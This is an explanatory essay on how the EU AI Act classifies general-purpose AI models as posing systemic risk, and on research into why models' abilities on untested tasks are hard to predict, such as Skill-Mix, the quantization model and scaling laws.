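# Why it is hard to tell whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk

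## How EU law classifies a general-purpose AI model, and why the answer depends on untested tasks

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one of its chapters has governed general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can write, translate, program and do much else, and other companies build them into their own products. Companies that put such a model on the EU market must, with some exceptions for open-source releases, document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and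 reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and guard the model against theft.

When a new model is nearly ready for release, its developer, which the Act calls the "provider", makes the first judgement about whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can confirm or correct that judgement, and its AI Office has had powers of enforcement over these providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The judgement is hard because systemic risk depends on what the model can do, and a general-purpose model can do many things that neither its developer nor the Commission has ever tried.

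### How a generative model is made

A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or audio. The ones that matter most here produce text. They are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of these weights. Training means adjusting them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe model development as a series of stages, two of which produce the model itself.

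In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares this forecast with the token that really does come next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real token would have looked more probable. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training drives down is

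$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the network gave to that token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum; if it gave only 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions geography, or translation, or chemistry. Bengio and colleagues put the duration of this stage at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which continues text well but is awkward to use.

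Post-training makes the base model more helpful. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They judge outputs by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by whether the answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement in these models has come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs. A model's abilities therefore do not all come from one stage, which matters when trying to predict them from a single number.

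After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A user describes a task in ordinary words, called the prompt, and the model continues from there. One person might ask it to translate a Finnish contract into English, another to find the fault in a piece of code, and a third to explain why a reaction needs a catalyst. "Multitask" here means that the model uses the same weights for all of these tasks.

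Software can also do many things by bundling fixed-purpose systems together, as a telephone does with its calculator, dictionary and map. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a proposal addressed to EU policymakers, distinguishes this kind of generality from the ability to do tasks "for which a system was not specifically trained". A regulator can get a full list of tasks from the maker of a bundle, because each task has its own component, but the maker of a single network can list only the tasks they have tried.

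The question is even more open than this suggests, because a model is rarely used on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts a chat window, web access and filters around a model such as GPT-5. The AI Act applies its systemic-risk test to the model, but Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that the surrounding components affect how the model performs. Some of what a model can do therefore depends on software that doesn't exist yet when the model goes on sale.

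### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act first separates general-purpose models from all others, then identifies the ones with systemic risk. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the definitions for both steps.

Under point (63) of that article, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into a variety of further systems or applications. Models that serve only research or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside. There is no list of tasks, and no rule for deciding when two tasks are distinct or how many make a wide range. The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help a little: under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision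 at scale, should count as general. (Self-supervision means that the data supply their own answers, as the next token does above.)

Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that lacks generality may not qualify even above this threshold, and a general one may qualify below it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

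Whether the protein model ESM3 counts as general-purpose AI under the Act depends partly on what counts as a distinct task. ESM3, made by EvolutionaryScale, works on a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and fills in whichever parts the user leaves blank. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) list five things it can do: generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given structure, annotate functions, and refine a design step by step. They think the Act leaves open whether these are five distinct tasks or five versions of one. They also think the Commission's guidelines settle the question against ESM3, because it does not generate human language and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among those out of scope. Yet Bengio and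 colleagues classify models that predict the structures of diverse biological molecules as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks.

(The compute figure in this case needs care. Qureshi and colleagues give $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the one anybody can download. A common approximation, six operations per parameter per token, gives only about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ for one pass over its 771 billion tokens, so the model would have needed some 165 passes to reach their figure. The number more plausibly belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model falls short of the Commission's $10^{23}$ as well as of its language criterion.)

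### The routes into the systemic-risk class

Two more definitions govern the second step. Under point (64) of Article 3, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its abilities are at least equal to those on record for the leading general-purpose models. Point (65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach (how many people or businesses use it) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that people build on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over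 autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Other writers use the term differently. Bengio and colleagues, for example, apply it to risks that result from widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on the labour market.

Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks). The second, in Article 51(1)(b), is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

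For the capability condition, Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for generality. How to count those operations and how well they track ability are large subjects in themselves. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission must adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

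For a decision under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As adopted in 2024 there are seven:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities;
- its impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
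- the number of registered end-users.

Some of the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk only require looking up a figure. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations is broader, because it also covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new and distinct ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has. The European Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in designating the models behind AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision). The criterion on inputs and outputs gives biological sequences as an example, so Qureshi and colleagues see designation as the easiest short-term way to bring ESM3 under the rules, provided that the Commission first accepts it as general-purpose.

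Reach appears in the definition of systemic risk and twice in the annex, but the definition ties the risk to high-impact capabilities. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports on a study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, who argue that a very widely used model can harm society even if it is not advanced.

### A relative test for an absolute quantity

The test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models, so the result can change even if the model does not. Article 3(2) defines risk without such a comparison, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The existence of a better model does not directly change either one.

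In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six expert studies on how to put this part of the Act into practice. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one capability score and sets the threshold at the score of a reference model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, serves as the example, but the method is meant to work with any other reference. The proposal also includes updating the whole framework every six months. A model exactly as capable as GPT-4o has high-impact capabilities if GPT-4o is the reference. It would lose that classification if an update made one of the leading models of 2026 the reference, even though anyone who could do harm with it before the update could still do the same harm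 afterwards.

Comparing a model with the leading ones can misjudge its risk in both directions. If all existing models were harmless, the best of them would still be classified as posing systemic risk. If the leading models were all dangerous, a model slightly behind them might be dangerous too and not be classified. In its 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through reach or through scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan and act). Designation exists for such cases, but its standard is also equivalence to the leading models.

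There was a sensible reason to base the law on capability. Estimating a model's capability requires knowing only about the model, while estimating its risk also requires knowing who will use it, for what, behind which safeguards and against which defences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk that is easier to evaluate. Whether the proxy is enough in law is in dispute, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient.

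Assessing a model's capability is easier than assessing its risk, but it is still hard because people discover capabilities gradually. The legislators accept in the European Commission's *Recital 111* that "the full range of capabilities" of a model may become clearer only after its release, or when the companies that deploy it begin to work with it. Yet the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training, before anyone has tested the finished model.

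Recital 111 also states that the thresholds and benchmarks used for classification should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard is demanding because the predictions must cover tasks that nobody has tested.

### The argument in four premises

One can set the difficulty out as an argument:

1. Whether a model poses systemic risk depends on what it can do over tasks that nobody has listed in advance.
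2. Assessors can test only a small sample of these tasks.
3. To infer from the tested tasks to the untested ones, they need a reliable account of how ability on one task bears on ability on another.
4. No available account is reliable enough for a single model and a single dangerous task.

Therefore the verdict on a single model is uncertain.

A model's legal classification can be certain even when its risk is not. A general-purpose model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP falls under the presumption whatever its capabilities, and stays there unless the Commission accepts a case for taking it out. Uncertainty about the risk also doesn't imply that any given model is dangerous. An uncertain verdict may be wrong in either direction, by putting costly duties on a harmless model or by missing a harmful one.

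Premise (1) follows from how harm comes about. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers could use a model to read network logs, find a flaw in the backup software, write a believable email in Polish to the night administrator, or work out which hour would do the most damage. These are ordinary tasks, similar to ones that thousands of people request legitimately, and the next attacker would need a different set, so no drafter of a law could have listed them all. One objection is that a list of harms would be enough, because assessors could start from each harm and test the steps that lead to it. The Code of Practice, a document that providers can follow to show compliance, already names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

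Premise (2), that evaluators can test only a small sample of tasks, follows almost from arithmetic alone. The EU has 24 official languages, so supposing 200 subjects and 50 kinds of request (summarise, correct, plan, and so on), there are 240,000 combinations, and varying the task length, tools or prompt wording would add more. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks, covering examination questions, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, software repair and machine-learning engineering. Their worked example uses four of the six, on a little over 30 models. One reply is to sample the demands that tasks make rather than the tasks themselves. Burden and colleagues attempt this by starting from 14 cognitive abilities and reducing them to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

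An assessor cannot infer from a score on one test alone how a model will do on a task that was not in it. Getting from "solves most competition mathematics problems" to "could plan the steps of a laboratory procedure" requires a further claim about how the two abilities go together, which is the point of premise (3). We make such claims about people all the time, usually without noticing. Someone who can do graduate-level science can presumably count the objects in a photograph, because the many people we have known are alike in this respect. Bengio and colleagues report that this inference fails for AI models, whose abilities are "jagged": leading systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science but still struggle to count objects in an image. A statistician might object that we don't need to know why abilities go together as long as they do, and that three composite scores capture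 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results in the analysis on which Hobbhahn and colleagues build.

The argument depends mostly on premise (4), especially its use of the word "single". A pattern can hold well across 30 models and still mislead about the thirty-first, particularly on a task unlike any in the benchmarks. That may be tolerable for a decision about a whole market, but it is much less so for a decision about one model and one way of causing mass harm, because that model may be the exception. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be no use in assessing biological capabilities, and that the collections of models and benchmarks behind such analyses are volatile. The editors of the Joint Research Centre's studies likewise write that many of these problems "still lack a widely accepted solution". The best answer to the premise is probably that it proves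 less than it seems to, because a crude account is enough to clear weak models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing a model for high-impact capabilities as soon as it did poorly on individual benchmarks.

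## How training on one objective teaches many tasks

Researchers have three main explanations for how a network trained only to predict the next token learns to translate, program and do arithmetic. The first is that the training text already contains practice at most of the tasks people later ask for. The second is that the network learns basic skills and can then combine them with almost no extra training. The third is that it learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most useful. Each explanation would give assessors a different way to infer a model's performance on untested tasks from its performance on tested ones, which premise (3) requires. The explanations are compatible, and all three are probably true to some extent.

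The explanations start from the idea that text is hard to predict without certain abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network does better to learn addition than to memorise sums if it has to continue "2534 + 7261 =" correctly. It also needs some physics to guess the next word in a conversation between two physicists. Training on prediction therefore rewards learning both addition and physics. The explanations differ over what the network can then do with a task that was not in the text.

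### How new a task can be

Tasks that no assessor has tested differ in how new they are to the model, and some may be familiar to it. The least new is another example of a known task, such as translating a Polish sentence that nobody has written before, when the model has already seen millions of translated sentences. A new combination requires known skills that never occurred together in training, such as explaining a Polish tenancy contract in a limerick. A new kind of task requires something that the model never learned in any form.

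Whether a task counts as a new kind or as a new combination of familiar skills depends on how finely one divides up skills. A board game invented this morning looks like a new kind of task, but playing it could also count as a combination of reading rules, keeping track of positions and looking ahead. Nobody has a list of skills that would settle such cases. The distinction still matters to an assessor because it affects how much can be concluded from test results. A model's results on a sample of translations are good evidence of how it will do on further translations. An attack on a hospital's computers is at least a new combination, so good results on the separate steps are weaker evidence that the model could carry out the whole attack.

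### Practice hidden in the training text

Radford and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a language model learns many tasks by predicting the next word, because ordinary web text is full of examples of them. A model that reads enough forum threads, for instance, will learn that answers follow questions. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point out that some tasks appear in web text explicitly. Many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the data one would choose to train a model on trivia. If such examples are the main reason models can do many tasks, much of what looks like generalisation to new tasks comes from training on those same tasks. A model should then do well on tasks common in its training text and badly on tasks missing from it.

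Sanh and colleagues did not try to find the hidden practice in an existing model. They supplied practice openly and measured whether a model got better at tasks outside it. They took a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters, and 62 public datasets, which they sorted into 12 tasks such as answering questions from memory and spotting paraphrases. Volunteers wrote instructions in ordinary English for each dataset, in several wordings. The team then held back every dataset for four of the tasks:

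- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference);
- working out what a pronoun refers to;
- choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word;
- picking the best ending for a passage.

They called the fine-tuned model T0. It matched or beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 9 of 11 datasets from the held-out tasks, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. The same T5 without the extra training did worse than T0 on all 11. On 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems such as logic grid puzzles, at least one version of T0 beat Google's baseline models. All these models are long out of date, but developers now routinely fine-tune on a wide mixture of instructions during post-training.

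T0 was trained on tasks explicitly, so the experiment does not settle whether GPT-3 gained its abilities from tasks hidden in its training text. It is also debatable how new the held-out tasks were. T0 had been trained to judge whether two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing, which is fairly similar to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets by format rather than by skill, and they admit that the categories are fuzzy. "Commonsense" datasets, for example, range from grade-school science to US cultural norms and graduate-level theorems.

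Another team found the opposite with a similar model called FLAN. At a comparable size of 8 billion parameters, training on many tasks made the model worse at tasks left out of that training. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement even at 3 billion. They think T5's different pre-training or their own more varied instructions could explain the conflict, but they did not settle it. Wording also affected their own results. On HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, T0's median accuracy rose from 34% to 58% when they left out the instruction.

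To apply the hidden-practice explanation to a single model, an assessor would have to search its training text for examples of the task. Developers rarely release that text. Even if the assessor had access, searching for a task is much harder than searching for a phrase, because people can pose the same task in many different ways. The assessor would also need to know how much practice is enough, and whether practice at parts of a task counts as practice at the whole.

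### Why combinations could come almost as early as single skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model can gain much of the ability to combine skills by practicing them individually. They assume that prediction loss keeps falling as models grow and work out what this implies about skills, without describing what happens inside the network.

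The theory uses a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. Lines join each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. Arora and Goyal assume only that each text needs some number $m$ of skills, drawn at random, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text, so nobody has to list the skills. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence picks the councilmen at once. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on this question, while a person has none.

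Part of any model's prediction loss is unavoidable, because the writer could have continued in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, comes from the model's shortcomings. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, Arora and Goyal use a formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss, and the other two terms are the excess. Making both $N$ and $D$ ten times larger roughly halves the excess, so it can fall a lot while the total hardly changes. The main assumption is that errors on the comprehension questions closely track the excess loss. If so, each tenfold increase in both $N$ and $D$ also roughly halves the errors.

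A low error rate on average could still hide a skill at which the model is hopeless, if all the errors fell on texts that need that skill. The random mixing of skills limits how often this can happen. Every text that the model gets wrong also needs other, mostly unrelated skills, so a small set of bad texts cannot pile up on a large share of the skills. Suppose the model errs on a fraction $\theta$ of texts. Then all but a fraction $u$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $e$, provided that

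$$H(\theta) < m\,\theta\;\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{ue}{\theta}\,\Big\|\,u\right)$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)$ measures how many ways there are to choose the bad texts, and $\mathrm{KL}(x\|u) = x\ln\frac{x}{u}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-u}$ measures how unlikely it is that a share $x$ of their links would land on a share $u$ of the skills by chance. With errors on 10% of texts and 8 skills per text, the condition guarantees an error rate of no more than about 31% on at least 80% of the skills. With 16 skills per text the 31% becomes about 24%. There is no guarantee for the remaining 20% of skills, and no way to tell which ones they are.

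The step from single skills to pairs uses a neat trick. Glue the texts together two at a time, at random, and count a glued text as an error if the model gets either half wrong. The error rate roughly doubles. If the model has meanwhile grown enough to halve its loss, the two effects cancel, and the same theorem now gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. So, by this reasoning, a model with ten times the parameters and data is as good at pairs as its predecessor was at single skills. Another tenfold increase does the same for sets of four, and one more for sets of eight. (Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each of these steps costs about a hundred times as much as the last.)

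This growth takes little training data compared with the number of combinations. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, there are 10,000 basic skills, and a model becomes good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, it would be good at most sets of eight skills. There are more than $10^{27}$ such sets, so the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

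The guarantee covers only text like the text the model trained on, so it extends to new examples and many new combinations but not to new kinds of task. Real text also comes in clusters such as finance, science or everyday conversation, and Arora and Goyal cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. A fall in the average loss therefore reveals little about a model's ability in a specific field such as virology. The derivation also concerns only prediction loss, so it leaves out what models gain from post-training.

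### Counting the combinations a model cannot have seen

*Skill-Mix* (2023), by Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including the same two researchers, tests this prediction. A program picks a few skills at random from a list of 101, and one of 100 uncommon topics, then prompts a model to write a short passage about the topic that shows all the skills at once. One prompt called for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Every skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so any large model will have been trained on text about it. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

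GPT-4, then the leading model, got full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. Between two skills and four, its predecessor GPT-3.5 fell from 53% to 8%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B fell from 28% to 0%. These scores are somewhat generous because they count only the best of each model's three attempts at every request.

A model might have done this by recalling passages from its training text, so Yu and colleagues estimated how many suitable passages there could be. Let $p_s$ be the average fraction of sentences that show a given skill, $p_t$ the fraction about a given topic, and $L$ the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with one particular set of $k$ skills and one particular topic is

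$$p_s^{\,k}\; p_t\; L$$

From a large public dataset, RedPajama, they took $p_s \le 0.0144$, $p_t \le 0.0022$ and $L \le 5\times10^{10}$. With five skills this comes to about 0.07, which means that at most 7% of the possible requests could match anything in the text. On the strictest version of the test GPT-4 succeeded with 12% of the five-skill requests. Even if it had copied every available match, 5 of those 12 percentage points would have to be new combinations. With six skills the expected number is only 0.001, against a success rate of 8%, so nearly all the successes must be new. (With four skills the formula gives almost five matching passages per request, and the argument proves nothing.)

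The weak point is the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. Rhetorical devices probably cluster in speeches and essays. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. If the real text were twice as large, recall could explain 14% of requests, and the case based on five skills would fail. The case based on six skills would hold until the text was about 80 times as large, so it is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 could produce combinations that were not in its training text. However, these were combinations of verbal skills in a few sentences, and it would be a further leap to infer that the model could produce a long technical plan.

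The same test offers some evidence on how success depends on a skill's frequency. In the strictest version, Yu and colleagues left out the 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of the text they examined. GPT-4's success with five skills fell from 24% to 12%, and GPT-3.5's success with three skills fell from 10% to 4%. But GPT-4 did no worse with two, three or four skills. Frequency seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can do, which is where an assessor most needs to predict success.

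Yu and colleagues also found, in preliminary results, that fine-tuning on sample answers raised scores somewhat. This could mean that a model can learn to combine skills, or just that the fine-tuning had prepared it for this particular test. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), separates the two possibilities by fine-tuning models on combinations of up to three skills and then testing them on combinations of up to five, including skills that never appeared in the fine-tuning.

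The list of skills in these tests comes from textbooks on subjects such as logic and rhetoric. A network may not divide up its abilities in the same way. For example, "use of metaphor" could correspond to hundreds of separate things inside the network, or to only part of one.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues go further and derive the whole course of learning from frequency. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns them in order of usefulness. The probability that the $k$-th quantum on the list helps with a randomly chosen piece of text falls off as

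$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that fixes how quickly skills become rare, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Let a text have loss $b$ while the model lacks the relevant skill and $a$ once the model has it. After the first $n$ skills the average loss is then approximately

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

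This is a smooth power law, although every step along the way is all or nothing.

For example, if $\alpha = 1$, the frequency of a skill falls with the square of its rank, so skill 1 matters for 61% of texts and skill 100 for about 6 in 100,000. Suppose also that the loss on a text is 1 before the model has the skill it requires and 0 afterwards.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on texts that need skill 100 |
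|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0579 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0120 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.00611 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00605 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.00303 | 0 |

When the model learns skill 100, its average loss falls by 1%, too little to notice on the loss curve. But for a user who needs that skill, the model has gone from useless to perfect. If learning a skill takes 1,000 examples of its use, for example, the model learns skill 100 after about 16 million texts and skill 200 after about 66 million.

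For real language models the curve is much flatter. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models. At that value a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss, so at any stage it still has an enormous number of rare skills to learn. How many skills a model can learn depends on both its size and its data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to the case where fresh text runs out, and derives that a larger network then gains less from its size.

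For an untested task, the theory suggests estimating how often the skill would have helped to predict the training text, then working out whether the model has learned skills that far down the list. Performance on a task that needs several skills improves gradually if those skills are scattered along the list, and abruptly if they are close together. This is one way to understand the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. But estimating a skill's frequency requires a way to recognise the skill in text, and nobody has one for something like "troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure".

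### A puzzle in which the theory can be exact

Michaud and colleagues first checked the mechanism on artificial data where they knew every skill. In their puzzle, multitask sparse parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones. The first part of the string indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following the power law above with $\alpha = 0.4$. A small network's loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at roughly the point expected from the subtask's frequency, while its average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built into this puzzle.

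Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a simpler model whose behaviour they could calculate in full. They write each skill as a function $g_k$ that gives the right answer on its own subtask and zero everywhere else. The model adds up these functions with weights $a_k b_k$, and training adjusts both factors. Because growth in one factor speeds up growth in the other, a skill starts slowly, takes off and then levels out. Its strength $R_k$ after training time $T$, as a fraction of the full strength $S$, is

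$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta\,p_k B^2 S T}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is a constant that allows for the time a real network needs to discover the skill in the first place. Frequency $p_k$ multiplies time in the exponent, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long. Nam and colleagues fitted $B$ to a network that was learning a single skill. With that one number they predicted when a two-layer network would acquire each of five skills, and a similar prediction in time held for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. In their setting, with $\alpha = 0.6$, the fifth skill takes about 13 times as long as the first.

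If assessors could do the same for a large language model, they could calibrate on a few common abilities and then forecast the rare dangerous ones. This works in the puzzle because the puzzle leaves out most of what makes language difficult. The model already contains the list of skills, and no input requires combining two of them.

### Looking for the steps in real language models

The evidence for separate steps in language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss fell sharply at one size, as the theory requires. For most, it fell at several sizes, which they could explain only by assuming that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They say discreteness is probably their "riskiest assumption" and concede that a smooth process might explain the same data more simply.

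They also tried to discover the skills automatically. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each skill, the theory predicts that they should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it. The method takes too much computation to use on large models, and most of its groups concern predicting one particular token, which a regulator would not recognise as an ability.

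Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for steps on a much larger scale, with over 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted one S-shaped drop to each token's loss. The drops had much the same shape and differed mainly in when they happened. They could reconstruct how fast the average loss fell from just the distribution of those times and one standard shape. Each token's loss also dropped at about the same point in runs with different random starts, which partly answers Michaud and colleagues' worry that apparent jumps might be noise. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts whose tokens' losses were about to drop, the loss fell 11% faster.

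This is good evidence that learning comes in bursts, but weaker evidence for quanta, partly because fitting a single drop to every token will produce a single drop even where there were several small ones. A token also doesn't correspond to a single skill, since predicting "Paris" in one sentence may take geography, grammar and a sense of the writer's style. And a sudden success need not mean that the learning was sudden. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up useful internal features before they mastered a whole task all at once.

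The power law does little to support the theory, because other assumptions lead to it too. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of data from two measurable properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the context grows. The formula has no adjustable constants and no list of skills, yet it closely matches the loss curves of models trained for the study on two collections of English text. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The same paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, and finds that it seems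 closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes them.

The order in which a model learns skills may also depend on more than their frequency. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but acknowledged that a hierarchy might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises recent research suggesting that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model might then learn a rare skill much earlier than that skill's own frequency would suggest. This is a serious problem for forecasts of dangerous abilities, which are often rare in text but depend on common ones.

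Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested for such dependence directly. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in uppercase or naming a country's capital, and chained them into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed nine open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through pre-training. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and mostly learned composite tasks after their parts. They learned copying first, then simple operations on words, and multistep arithmetic near the end. The orders agreed when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, but not when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score.

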